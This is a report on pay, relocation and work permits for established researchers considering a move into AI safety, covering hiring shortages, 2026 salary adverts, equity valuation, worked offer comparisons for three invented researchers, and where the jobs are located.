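# Pay, Relocation and Work Permits for Researchers Moving into AI Safety

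## Who is moving, who hires them, and what a move requires

AI safety research is technical and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm by accident, through misuse, or because a system pursues something its makers did not intend. Much of it is alignment research. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes this in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* as the question of how to build AI that does what people intend, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human control.

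AI safety is a small field. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025 and 500 on non-technical work, up from a total of 400 three years earlier. Many newcomers are early in their careers, but some already have a career in another science. In July 2026, *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* (Nichols, 2026) reported that Tsimerman, a Fields medallist at the University of Toronto, was joining OpenAI. He called AI safety the most important issue of our time and thought a machine-learning lab was the best place to work on it.

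Tsimerman is an extreme case of an established researcher, meaning someone with a doctorate or equivalent, a publication record and usually ten or more years of work in a field. Less famous people are considering the same step. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, written by a mathematician, describes senior researchers leaving for AI companies and colleagues asking what they should do now that AI systems prove theorems. Most of that worry is about jobs, though, and joining an AI company doesn't necessarily mean moving into safety. *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next* consists of interviews with professionals who did have safety in mind and who averaged 15 years of experience.

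### The four kinds of employer

Universities are the most familiar employers. Dirk Bergemann, an economist who holds a named chair at Yale, works with colleagues on rules and incentives for controlling AI systems. The Alignment Project, a fund led by AISI, finances the work. It chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications across 42 countries.

A safety nonprofit is a charity or institute that mainly researches AI risk or trains people to do so. For example, METR, in Berkeley, is funded by donations and assesses the risks of AI companies' newest models.

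Government institutes test or study advanced AI for a state. The British one, AISI, says on its page for *The Alignment Project* that it has over 100 technical staff. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Where people work affects which models they can study. David Krueger, a machine-learning academic, told the news outlet Transformer that many researchers think work on the best models has to happen in industry (*The perils of AI safety's insularity*). But access varies within the companies, and some employees report having little more than academics do.

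Weronika (2026) analysed 3,654 postings that the careers charity 80,000 Hours put on its job board between March 2023 and March 2026, which gives a rough idea of how much each kind of employer advertises. Weronika was then a fellow on the Astra Fellowship, a training programme in AI safety.

| Kind of employer | Example | Postings | Postings that call for research skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | Yale | 229 | 196 (86%) |
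| Safety nonprofit | METR | 440 | 205 (47%) |
| Government institute | AISI | 386 | 186 (48%) |
| Frontier lab | OpenAI | 645 | 239 (37%) |

The labs advertise most, but nearly half of their postings call for information security skills. The four kinds of employer advertise surprisingly similar numbers of research posts. The categories are loose. The government row includes ordinary regulators and the European Commission, and AISI accounts for 215 of the row's 386 postings. More than half of all the postings fit none of the four rows, because Weronika sorted employers by simple rules and left out many small companies.

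### Why organisations want senior people

The main reason is a shortage of supervisors. The fullest account of this shortage comes from MATS Research, which runs a mentored fellowship (a paid, fixed-term research placement) for people entering the field. John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and they included funders, think tanks, labs and government bodies. Teichman presents the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study.

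Junior researchers need someone experienced to guide and check their work, and each senior researcher can do that for only a few people before quality drops. An organisation may therefore have the money to hire ten beginners but not enough senior researchers to supervise them. It gives its few places to people who can set their own research agenda and contribute almost at once. A hiring mistake is also more harmful when supervision is scarce, because a struggling recruit takes up senior researchers' time. So managers look for a recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they know, and they trust it more than credentials, interviews or even publications.

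An established researcher from another field, such as a physicist who has run a research group for 15 years, can work alone and supervise others, but nobody in AI safety has seen them do it. Academic references don't help much because, as one of Teichman's interviewees complained, every professor calls their students brilliant. Fellowships exist partly to address this, since a mentor who has observed a newcomer for some months can vouch for them. But *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* calls it "a bit unreasonable" to expect established people to leave a job and accept a large pay cut for three months with no stable post at the end.

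AI tools seem to be raising hiring standards further. Teichman heard that experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while juniors often accept it and build on it. The organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, and more people with research taste, the ability to pick promising problems and scope them sensibly. The labs mostly fill jobs building safety methods into products from their own engineering staff, so an outside scientist has a better chance at the research posts.

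*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review also by Weronika, reaches a similar conclusion from broader evidence. In late April 2026, Weronika gathered every post and document that turned up on hiring needs and training routes from roughly the previous three years, dropped those that looked unreliable or out of date, and added conversations with people in the field. The review describes a strong supply of young researchers and a shortage of senior ones who could mentor them, with research managers especially hard to find. Weronika expects fellowships to turn out 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, or three to four for each of the 600 full-time technical workers estimated in 2025, and it's hard to see who would supervise them all.

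The review and the interviews are closer to one piece of evidence than to two, because Teichman's article is one of the review's main sources on senior researchers. Weronika had been around the field for four months and warns readers that most of the review's material comes from a few prolific publishers, above all MATS and its co-leader Ryan Kidd.

BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* draws on separate conversations with more than ten hiring managers. They wanted people who care about AI risk and can take ownership of work and lead it independently, and they accepted a strong record from outside the field instead of years of experience in it. BlueDot has some stake in this finding, as MATS does, because it offers an introductory course and recommends it in the same article.

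*年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 金融界, relayed an August 2026 Business Insider interview with METR's founder, Beth Barnes. Barnes wanted to expand METR's team of 35 to many times that size and said it could raise the money. But METR could not find enough people to hire, even with salaries advertised at up to $503,000.

*What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025), however, concluded that nobody needs ten or more years of experience to contribute. It draws on a 2025 survey of 38 leaders of AI safety organisations by Conor Barnes of 80,000 Hours and Benjamin Todd. Several respondents thought one to three years in a relevant skill, plus a course or fellowship, could be enough. But they excluded technical AI research, where most physicists and mathematicians would apply, from that advice. The employers found it hardest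 to hire chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know AI, a list that does not include professors from other sciences. The case that organisations want people who need little supervision looks solid, but it is much less clear that they want senior scientists from any field.

### What the advertised jobs show

Published vacancies also favour senior candidates. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covers 69 roles open at eight organisations on 17 June 2026, taken from the employers' own hiring systems. About 46% had an explicitly senior title. Only 6%, about four roles, were open to people early in their careers, meaning that they had a title such as "intern" or "fellow" or stated a minimum of two years' experience or less.

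AIS Hiring Snapshot's *Method & limitations* (2026) defines "senior" loosely, counting any title that contains "manager", "lead" or "chief", so it includes chiefs of staff who do no research. Only 11 of the 69 roles stated a minimum number of years of experience, and the median among those was four, far less than a professor has. Weronika's postings suggest that leadership in this field is often management, since 52% of 349 leadership roles called for management skills and under 9% for research.

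The sample is also narrow. According to AIS Hiring Snapshot's *Coverage roster* (2026), Goodfire, the Center for AI Safety and Apollo Research supplied 51 of the 69 roles, and METR supplied three. The headline figures cover a single day and leave out universities and frontier labs, along with nonprofits such as Redwood Research whose vacancies the software could not read.

A larger problem is that many senior jobs are never publicly advertised. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) reports that employers often say they would love to hire people with decades of experience, but that such roles may not be advertised. Vacancy counts therefore probably understate the demand for senior people, and an established researcher may do better by approaching organisations directly than by searching job boards.

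### Four conditions that have to hold together

An offer does not make a move possible. A reader of *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* objected that talk of talent usually means talent in the United States and Europe, where most of the jobs and fellowships are, and asked about researchers elsewhere who face closed doors. For someone who would have to relocate, four things need to be true at the same time:

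- The pay is acceptable. It need not match the best offer on the market, but it has to support the household and whoever else depends on it.
- The place is tolerable. Much of the work happens in a few expensive cities, and policy jobs often require living in Washington or Brussels.
- The law allows the person to do this job in that country. Some government posts also require citizenship or a security clearance.
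- The family can come, or can wait.

A move can go ahead only if all four conditions are met. Suppose, for illustration, that each condition held for 70% of willing candidates and that the four were independent. About 24% would meet them all (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). In practice, the conditions affect one another. A salary that suits one person may not support a family of four in an expensive city, and a permit that bars a partner from working leaves a two-income couple with one income. Someone whose employer agrees to let them work from home avoids most of these problems.

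A *temporary permit* lets a foreigner live and work in a country for a fixed period, often in one job for one employer. If the job ends early, the holder usually has a limited time to find another or leave. *Permanent residence* has no end date and generally lets the holder change employers freely. It is not citizenship, and the holder can lose it after a long absence.

A *sponsor* is an employer or institution that applies for a foreign worker's permit or vouches for the worker. Sponsorship takes money and paperwork, and a nonprofit of 20 people may never have done it before. Some countries also let people with a strong enough record apply without an employer. A *dependant* is a partner or child whose right to live in the country depends on the worker's permit, so if the worker loses the job, the whole family may have to leave.

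### Three invented researchers

The three people below and their figures are invented. The figures are round numbers in US dollars. Each person has a doctorate, at least 15 years of published research and no previous work in AI safety.

| | The physicist | The mathematician | The statistician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post | Tenured professor, American Midwest | Professor, India | Senior lecturer, Nigeria |
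| Age | 49 | 46 | 41 |
| Citizenship | United States | India | Nigeria |
| Salary per year | $140,000 | $40,000 | $8,000 |
| Household | Lives alone | Partner earning $20,000; children aged 8 and 14 | Lives alone; gives two elderly parents $3,000 a year |
| Savings | $150,000 | $60,000 | $5,000 |

The physicist can take a job anywhere in the United States without government permission and has no family to move, so only pay and place remain to be settled. The mathematician has all four conditions to settle. Being born in India will matter because American queues for permanent residence depend on country of birth, and the older child's age will matter because children eventually become too old to count as dependants. The statistician would gain the most from a foreign salary but has the least money to spend on getting one. The statistician's parents will also need their $3,000 every year, wherever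 the statistician lives.

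## What the work pays and how to compare offers

An established researcher who leaves a university for AI safety may multiply their income or take a pay cut, depending mainly on the employer. Most job adverts state only a salary, so they show only part of the difference. *Total compensation* is salary plus bonus, equity, pension and other benefits, per year. *Equity* means shares or rights to shares, which companies usually hand over in instalments over several years. Frontier labs offer equity, but nonprofits can't because they have no shares.

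### Advertised salaries in 2026

Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026), an advert from March, offers $350,000 to $500,000 plus equity and benefits. OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research* (2026), from April, offers $295,000 to $445,000 plus equity, with performance bonuses for some staff. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* has a higher salary range of $380,000 to $500,000, plus equity, and doesn't require earlier work on safety. Applicants do need to understand research on the most advanced models, so this job would suit a physicist who has trained neural networks better than one who has only worked with pencil and paper.

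Google's salaries are lower. In June, Google (2026) offered $262,000 to $365,000 for a senior staff post building safety into its Gemini models, with a target bonus of 25% and equity. Its August advert, *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), gave a range of $174,000 to $253,000. Both ranges leave out a large part of the pay. According to Google's *Frontier AI Research Scientist, DeepMind*, the salary ranges in the company's US adverts cover only base salary.

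METR (2026), a nonprofit, advertises a base salary of $285,548 to $503,116 for members of its technical staff, and will consider "much higher" pay for very experienced and exceptional researchers. The bottom of that range is above the top of Google's range for a research engineer. METR says on its *Careers* page that its base salaries are competitive with those of top AI labs and that it will match pension savings up to 8% of salary. However, the post is mainly for people who can build and run tests of AI systems, and less for research scientists.

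METR probably pays near the top of the nonprofit range. *Research Scientist*, an advert from FAR AI, another safety nonprofit, offers $80,000 to $175,000 for remote work from anywhere in the world, but it is undated and may be old. In May 2026 FAR AI was looking for a research lead at $170,000 to $270,000.

US nonprofits must disclose each year, on a tax return called Form 990, what they pay their officers, directors and highest-paid employees who earn more than $100,000. In the 2023 returns of organisations in AI safety and effective altruism (a movement to do as much good as possible with limited money and time), the most common pay was about $178,000, though organisations of similar size paid quite different amounts for equivalent roles. These figures are now three years old and leave out many people who earn less than $100,000. Anyone can look up an employer's returns on ProPublica's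 Nonprofit Explorer website, which makes sense to do before negotiating.

British government pay is lower again. UK AISI's *Misuse Red Team* advert, which closes on 30 September 2026, lists salaries from £65,000 to £145,000 across five levels. Each salary combines a base with a "technical allowance", which UK AISI's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* describes as part of the normal pay packet, for staff to spend as they like. But the 28.97% pension contribution applies only to the base. At the top level the base is £74,605, so the institute pays £21,613 a year into the pension, bringing salary and pension together to £166,613. Applying the percentage to the full £145,000 would give a contribution of about £42,000, which is about £20,000 too high.

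| Employer and post | Date | Salary per year | On top of salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agent safety | Undated | $380,000–500,000 | Equity |
| Anthropic, alignment science | March 2026 | $350,000–500,000 | Equity, benefits |
| OpenAI, misalignment | April 2026 | $295,000–445,000 | Equity, some bonuses |
| METR, technical staff | March 2026 | $285,548–503,116 | Pension match up to 8% |
| Google, senior staff | June 2026 | $262,000–365,000 | 25% target bonus, equity |
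| Google, research engineer | August 2026 | $174,000–253,000 | Equity |
| FAR AI, research scientist | Undated | $80,000–175,000 | Not stated |
| UK AISI, five levels | September 2026 | £65,000–145,000 | Pension, 28.97% of base |

Even the stated salary can be unclear. OpenAI's *Data Scientist, Safety* posting, which calls for statistical skills like those of the invented statistician, gives a range of $230,000 to $325,000 in the text and $265,000 to $380,000 at the foot of the page. A candidate should ask which range applies before naming a figure.

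### How far university pay has fallen behind

US university faculty across all subjects earned an average of $79,421 in 2021, in 2015 dollars, slightly less than in 2001. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) uses this official figure to check its own data on 42,000 AI researchers. In those data, AI researchers at universities earned an average of $87,000 in 2021, in 2021 dollars. After inflation, that was 22% less than in 2001, probably in part because the field has grown and brought in more PhD students and part-time teachers. The hypothetical physicist, on $140,000, earns well above both averages.

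The economists linked the authors in a large database of academic papers to US Census Bureau records of jobs and earnings from 2001 to 2021. They counted people as AI researchers if they had published more papers in AI or a neighbouring field, such as computer vision or mathematical optimisation, than in anything else. "Industry" in the study means every employer outside higher education, so it would include a nonprofit such as METR.

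An AI researcher had to earn $595,000 to be among the top 1% of earners in industry in 2001, and $1.94 million in 2021. At universities the threshold rose only from $301,000 to $392,000, so the gap grew roughly fivefold, from $294,000 to about $1.5 million. The true gap is probably wider, because the records include shares received and options exercised but leave out unexercised options and later gains in share prices.

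Further down the pay scale the gap is much smaller:

| AI researchers (2015 dollars) | Industry | University | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the top 1%, 2021 | $1,940,000 | $392,000 | $1,548,000 |
| Threshold for the top 10%, 2021 | $517,300 | $185,700 | $331,600 |
| Average for men, 2011–2021 | $158,000 | $93,000 | $65,000 |
| Average for women, 2011–2021 | $113,000 | $77,000 | $36,000 |

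Industry employed 48% of AI researchers in 2001 and 68% in 2019. Most who leave universities are young. In 2021, 6.6% of university AI researchers under 40 left for industry, compared with 1.1% of those aged 40 or over. About 70% of those who left were still in industry five years later. After 2017, young researchers increasingly joined firms that were at least 20 years old and had 1,000 or more employees. That group includes Google but not OpenAI or Anthropic, which are too young. Researchers over 45 seldom joined information companies and tended to go into healthcare.

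Akcigit and colleagues also estimated how a move affects pay by comparing AI researchers who left a university for industry with others of the same age and field who moved between universities. Three years later, the earnings of those who went to industry had risen 63% relative to the comparison group. For scientists in general, the figure was 23%.

The 63% rise may be a poor guide for established researchers. Before they moved, the people who went to industry earned on average about 37% less than those who changed universities, so a 63% rise only brings them roughly level. The estimate therefore seems to describe mainly junior researchers catching up, and a tenured professor on a good salary could gain far more or far less.

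Foreign-born researchers have done well in this market. Between 2001–2010 and 2011–2021, the US-born share of AI researchers in industry fell from 51% to 45%, while the Chinese-born share rose from 15% to 19% and the Indian-born share from 8% to 10%. The total more than doubled, and the number of US-born researchers grew by about 4,300, so industry did not replace Americans with foreigners. Several foreign-born groups earned more than the US-born, whose pay also grew more slowly. This is only mildly encouraging for someone in India or Nigeria, because everyone in the data already had a job in the United States. The data don't include people abroad who would have taken a job at these salaries but could not get a permit.

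### Why the top figures don't apply to most newcomers

The $1.5 million gap is almost useless for estimating what an ecologist or a philosopher would earn in AI safety. It is the difference in pay between the best-paid people in industry and the best-paid people at universities. These are different people, so the gap doesn't measure the raise anyone received for moving. Everyone in the sample had published mainly in AI or close to it. Companies bid against one another for people who can improve their commercial models, and very few bid for ecologists. Among scientists of all fields, the same gap at the top grew by 75% over the two decades, compared with about 400% in AI. A philosopher hired by a lab may still earn several times a university salary, but the lab would set that salary on its normal pay scale, not in a bidding war.

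*The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, covers a wider range of pay, from about $50,000 a year for a postdoc to around $1 million for most researchers at frontier labs and over $30 million for a few superstars. Epoch AI calls these ballpark estimates. It took the academic figures from surveys, the ordinary lab figure from pay reported on Levels.fyi for two grades of OpenAI researcher, and the superstar figure from news reports, which makes that figure the least reliable. If the $1 million figure is right, the advertised salary is about half or less of a typical lab researcher's total compensation.

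Epoch AI explains the extreme salaries with an idea from the economist Sherwin Rosen. Small differences in ability lead to huge differences in pay when one person's work reaches a very large market and several slightly weaker people can't replace that person. Suppose a lab can run ten large experiments at a time. One researcher learns something useful from three of them, and everyone else learns from two. Hiring more of the others doesn't help, because they learn the same two things. The third insight may improve a product with close to a billion users, so the lab will pay a great deal for it.

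Candidates who have shown good research taste in work on large models have an advantage. A newcomer from another field hasn't had a chance to show it and can expect an offer within the advertised range.

### What a grant of shares is worth

Candidates find equity the hardest part of a lab's offer to value. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, which made this easier for its own candidates because they can now look up the share price. They still can't know what the price will be when they receive their shares.

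Suppose a lab grants a new employee 10,000 shares, to be handed over in equal parts over four years, when the price is $80. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The offer letter may describe this as $800,000 of equity, or $200,000 a year. What the employee actually gets depends on the later price:

| Share price | Whole grant | Per year | Options on 10,000 shares at $60 |
|---|---|---|---|
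| $40 | $400,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| $80 | $800,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| $120 | $1,200,000 | $300,000 | $600,000 |

The last column shows why the type of equity matters. An *option* is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, here $60. When the market price is $80, each option is worth $20. At $40 it is worth nothing, because nobody would pay $60 for a $40 share. An option is therefore riskier than a share. Someone comparing offers needs to know which type of equity the lab is offering, how many shares or options, and at what price.

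The timetable matters just as much. In this example, an employee who leaves after one year keeps a quarter of the shares, and some companies give none to those who leave sooner. Staff often have to wait some months after the company goes public before they can sell. In the United States, they usually owe income tax when they receive the shares, even if they don't sell any.

Equity also ties a person's savings to their employer. If the lab does badly, the shares may lose half their value in the same month that it cuts jobs. It's sensible to sell some of the shares when the rules allow, and to count them at half their current price in a household budget. Safety researchers face a further problem, because their wealth grows when the company whose risks they study does well. Those who would rather give some of that wealth away can ask about donation matching, which Anthropic offers.

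### Comparing offers for the physicist

A fair comparison uses the same currency and a full year of pre-tax income for every offer. The steps below go from the most certain income to the least certain.

1. Write down the salary alone. This is what pays the rent.
2. Add the bonus, but not all of it. A 25% target on a $300,000 salary is $75,000, and a cautious candidate might count half.
3. Add one year's equity at half the current share price.
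4. Add what the employer pays into the pension. The employee's own contributions come out of salary and don't count again.
5. Subtract any consulting or other outside income that the new employer would forbid.
6. Spread a short contract over the time it really covers. A one-year contract at $120,000 followed by six months of job hunting pays $80,000 a year.
7. Ask what happens if the job ends, and put a price on the security of the old one.

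Step 5 affects a minority of academics. Akcigit and colleagues found that 11.5% of university AI researchers had a second job outside academia in 2017–2021, up from 9.9% before 2017. The real share is probably higher, because the records leave out most income from contracting and consulting.

Suppose the physicist's university pays $14,000 a year into a pension and consulting brings in another $10,000. With the $140,000 salary, the current job is worth $164,000 a year. The table compares it with three offers: a lab salary of $400,000 with the hypothetical share grant, the lowest salary in METR's range with its full pension match, and $120,000 from a less wealthy nonprofit.

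| Per year | University | Lab | METR | Other nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $140,000 | $400,000 | $286,000 | $120,000 |
| Equity at half price | – | $100,000 | – | – |
| Employer's pension payment | $14,000 | – | $23,000 | – |
| Consulting | $10,000 | – | – | – |
| Total | $164,000 | $500,000 | $309,000 | $120,000 |
| Change | | +$336,000 | +$145,000 | −$44,000 |

The physicist earns more at the lab even if the shares become worthless. Moving to a nonprofit may bring a large raise or a pay cut of more than a quarter, so nonprofit status alone is a poor guide to pay.

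Pay at AISI falls in between. At an assumed $1.30 to the pound, the top level is worth about $217,000 with pension, or $53,000 more than the university job. The lowest salary at the third of the five levels comes to about $160,000, slightly less than the physicist receives now.

The table leaves out tenure, which protects the physicist's income until retirement. One way to price it is to ask how long the new job would have to last to make up for losing it. Suppose the physicist, who is 49, would otherwise stay at the university until 67, and that after the new job ended the best available work paid $80,000. Each remaining year would then cost $84,000 compared with staying. If the new job lasts *n* years, the physicist breaks even when

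*n* × (yearly gain) = (18 − *n*) × $84,000

At the lab, where the gain is $336,000, *n* is 3.6 years, or 4.7 years if the shares turn out to be worthless. At METR it is 6.6 years, and at the nonprofit that pays $120,000 the physicist never makes up the loss. These results ignore raises, interest and tax. Tax would lengthen the break-even times because it takes a bigger share of a high income than of a low one.

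The $80,000 value placed on tenure is the most doubtful assumption. Tenure would be worth little if the physicist could easily find another safety job at similar pay, but a lot if the safety field shrinks and former professors struggle to get back into universities.

Unpaid leave removes most of this risk. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, for example, took leave from Stanford to lead AI work at Google Cloud. A physicist who could return to the same chair after two years at the lower-paying nonprofit would lose $88,000, which savings of $150,000 would cover. Established researchers should ask their university about leave before they negotiate with anyone else, because the answer may determine which offers they can afford to consider.

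Researchers who move to industry may also publish less. Akcigit and colleagues found that three years after leaving for industry, AI researchers were publishing almost two-thirds fewer papers a year than they otherwise would have, while their patents multiplied. Anyone who hopes to return to a university will need a publication record. Candidates should ask how the employer decides what staff may publish and how long approval takes.

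### The mathematician and the statistician

Every salary in the table of adverts is above the $60,000 that the mathematician and their partner earn together in India, so the family's income would rise even if the partner couldn't work after the move. At an employer such as METR, it would more than quadruple.

AISI's lowest salary, £65,000, is about $84,500, only $24,500 more than the family has now. London rent and childcare for a family of four could easily use that up. After living costs, the family would therefore have more money at a lab or at METR, but might not at AISI's lower levels. Remote work for FAR AI at $80,000 or more might suit them better, since both partners could keep working and they would avoid London rents, though some employers pay remote staff less in cheaper countries.

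The statistician, who earns $8,000 in Nigeria, would earn more everywhere. Even the bottom of FAR AI's range is ten times that salary. The $3,000 for the statistician's parents is 37.5% of the present salary and would be less than 4% of the new one.

The length of the contract matters more to the statistician than the exact salary. Someone who loses a job abroad after a year and has $5,000 in savings could support their parents for 20 months, but would have nothing left to live on. A three-year contract at $80,000 could be better than one year at $150,000, especially if the first months' pay has to cover the move.

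### Does modest pay select for commitment?

Some nonprofits keep salaries low on purpose. They argue that modest pay attracts people who care about the work and puts off those who mainly want money, and that the money saved can do good elsewhere. Critics reply that low pay selects for people with savings, a well-paid partner and no children.

Some evidence suggests that scientists will give up money for things they value. According to *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, an essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security, industry research jobs that allow publication attract people at salaries about 20% lower than comparable jobs that forbid it. People who accept the lower salary presumably care more about publishing than those who refuse it. The same could be true of preventing harm from AI, although nobody in these studies was choosing between a mission and money.

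The charity incubator AIM kept pay low for years and recently changed part of that policy. It helps people start charities that work on problems such as poverty and factory farming rather than AI safety, but it recruits people with similar motives. Until 2026 its full-time staff all earned about £42,000 to £55,000, whatever their seniority. AIM saw benefits in this, because staff argued little about pay and the charities it launched copied its thrift.

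In an April 2026 survey of AIM's staff, 47% of respondents relied on a partner, family or friends to make ends meet, 88% were saving less for the long term than they wanted, and 35% were at least somewhat likely to look for another job within a year if their salary didn't change. AIM had also lost its preferred candidate at least three times in 18 months over a salary gap of about £5,000 a year. It concluded that low, flat pay favours people "who can afford to care at these prices".

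AIM chose to pay staff according to need. Those in London now ask for between £40,000 and £90,000, depending on circumstances such as children, health and debts, and AIM doesn't negotiate or question how they live. The average salary rose by only about £10,000, and requests stayed well below the maximum, although outsiders had warned that everyone would ask for it.

This is useful evidence from an organisation that had reasons to defend its old policy, but the sample is small. AIM has a little over 20 staff, so 47% is about ten people. All the staff had accepted the old salaries, so the survey leaves out people whom low pay kept away, and the finding that 94% of staff support pay by need doesn't show what outsiders would think of it. AIM expects future recruits to ask for more than its present staff do.

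Both sides are probably right about different levels of pay. A scientist who accepts $320,000 instead of $400,000 can still support almost any household, so the choice is some evidence of what they care about. At lower salaries, the choice reflects their circumstances more. On AIM's old median salary, about £49,000 or $64,000, the American physicist would earn less than half their present salary, but someone with ample savings and no dependants could manage on it for years. The mathematician might care just as much and have to refuse, because $64,000 won't support a family of four in London. The statistician would earn eight times as much as before, so they would have good reason to accept whether or not they cared about the mission.

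## Where the jobs are and what living there costs

About half of the open research jobs in AI safety are in the San Francisco Bay Area, an expensive region that includes Berkeley and Oakland. London has the second-largest share.

### Counting the jobs

*Jobs*, an online listing that gives a location for each post, is the best recent guide to where the jobs are. A hand sort of its adverts found 102 AI research roles posted between October 2025 and 6 March 2026. Of these, 50 were open in the Bay Area, including 32 only there, and 23 were open in London, including 15 only there. Another 28 were only in other cities, such as Montreal, Boston, Tel Aviv and Shanghai. Fifteen offered a remote option. The groups overlap because some employers offer one job in several places, and another person sorting the same adverts might count slightly different roles as AI research.

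In November 2026, 80,000 Hours listed 248 open AI roles on its page of recommended employers. Employers tagged US West Coast had 153, and employers tagged UK had 68. These tags apply to employers rather than individual jobs. Google DeepMind's 28 roles carry only a UK tag, although *Jobs* lists DeepMind research posts in the Bay Area. METR has a remote tag, but its three research posts on *Jobs* were all in the Bay Area. The page also has no role count for METR or AISI.

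*AI Hiring Geography* (unitedideas, 2026) sorted 4,931 AI jobs of every kind by location in April. In an older, undated count of the 80,000 Hours job board, 61 of 112 AI safety and policy roles were in San Francisco and 16 were in London.

| Count | Roles | Bay Area | London | Only elsewhere | Remote possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Jobs*, AI research, March 2026 | 102 | 49% | 23% | 27% | 15% |
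| 80,000 Hours, November 2026 | 248 | 62% (West Coast) | 27% (UK) | 9% | 21% |
| All AI jobs, April 2026 | 4,931 | 48% | 6% | 34% | 12% |
| 80,000 Hours board, older count | 112 | 54% | 14% | 31%, with remote | – |

The Bay Area's share of AI safety jobs is about the same as its share of AI jobs in general. London has a much larger share of safety jobs than of AI jobs in general, probably because DeepMind, AISI and Apollo Research all hire there. The comparison is rough because unitedideas could not identify the location of another 1,519 jobs.

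These counts leave out jobs that employers never advertise, many of which are senior. Weronika adds that some vacancies may be advertised twice, while some adverts may cover several vacancies. 80,000 Hours also thinks it may find nonprofit jobs more easily than jobs in less open sectors, because it is a nonprofit.

Only 6% of Weronika's postings came from universities. But universities are spread over many more cities than the labs are, so a professor who is happy to do safety research at another university can choose from more places than the table shows.

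Jobs with several locations can also be counted more than once. *Effective altruism jobs*, a listing from June 2026, included a single research post at the think tank RAND that was open in Washington, San Francisco, Boston, Santa Monica and Pittsburgh, and remotely, so a count by location could include it six times. Even one employer's rules can differ between jobs, so candidates should check the locations of the particular job they want. FAR AI's undated advert for a research scientist allowed remote work from anywhere, but *Jobs* listed that title in January 2026 as Bay Area only, while FAR AI's research engineers could still work remotely. The remote job that seemed to suit the mathematician may no longer exist.

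### Why the jobs cluster

OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, and DeepMind is based in London. The companies settled where many skilled people already lived. Brookings found in *New data shows that without intervention, generative AI jobs will continue to cluster* that ten metropolitan areas had over 60% of US job postings in generative AI in the year to July 2023. It attributes this partly to the deep pools of specialists that digital industries need. *Location Discussion Takeaways*, notes from an old debate about where a community close to AI safety should live, describes a similar pattern in Berkeley, with able people continuing to arrive for technology jobs or to study at the university.

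Being near the labs helps a nonprofit but isn't necessary for its research, whereas office rules require most of the labs' own staff to come in. OpenAI's standard job adverts have asked for three days a week in the office, and Anthropic's have asked for at least a quarter of working time. Someone living in another American city could meet Anthropic's minimum by flying in for one week a month, but that would hardly be practical from India.

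Some nonprofits are stricter than the labs. In its *Founding Recruiter* advert, the Center for AI Safety accepts only local candidates and requires work in its San Francisco office. *Content Project Manager*, an advert on the job board PCDN, requires full-time attendance at a San Francisco office and a start within two weeks, which rules out anyone who still needs a work permit. Neither is a research job. Open Philanthropy preferred San Francisco but allowed remote work in an older advert for people who choose which safety research to fund, *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety*.

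Shared offices give researchers a reason to work in person, even when they don't have to. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, runs a building that hosts much of the Bay Area's AI safety work, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 406*. Constellation's own staff must work there in person. A few organisations also share venues for events and training. One of these venues, Lighthaven, hosts the MATS fellowship, according to *An EA's guide to Berkeley and the Bay Area*. In London, the policy institute GovAI has tried offering desks to outsiders and holding networking events in a new office, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

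These buildings matter because managers rely heavily on people they know. A researcher who spends six months at Constellation will meet several possible referees, while one who stays in Lagos will have to meet them online. Being there is an advantage only in principle, but for a senior outsider without a reference it may matter more than any office rule.

Employers may require candidates to attend in person during hiring even when the job is remote. One person interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* said that in-person work tests lasting several days are hard for candidates outside a few places, who have to arrange travel, visas and time off. Some of the organisations Teichman interviewed for MATS would like four-week trials. An American professor could do one during the summer break, but the statistician in Nigeria would need a visa and might not get the job afterwards.

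Security rules on access to models usually tie people to an employer and a country, and less often to a city. Teichman found that nobody outside a lab can study how to build safety methods into its products. But *Jobs* lists Anthropic's safety fellowship as open in San Francisco, in London, or remotely within the United States, Britain or Canada. OpenAI's biosafety specialist job, listed on *Effective altruism jobs*, is "remote" only for San Francisco and Seattle. Tax and employment law could explain such limits as well as security does. A candidate who wants to work from home should ask which models they could use there, since a remote job without access to the best ones may not be worth taking.

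### What employers pay for living in a city

Some employers publish a different salary for each city, which shows how much more they pay in expensive ones. Two nonprofit adverts on the job site Escape the City list salaries this way, with deadlines in August and September 2026. Neither is for a researcher, but the differences between cities are almost the same in both.

| Location | First job | Second job |
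|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | $126,000–163,000 | $136,000–176,000 |
| Washington | $111,000–144,000 | $119,000–155,000 |
| London | £78,000–101,000 | £84,000–109,000 |
| Remote, United States | $97,000–125,000 | $104,000–135,000 |
| Remote, other countries | $88,000–114,000 | £72,000–94,000 |

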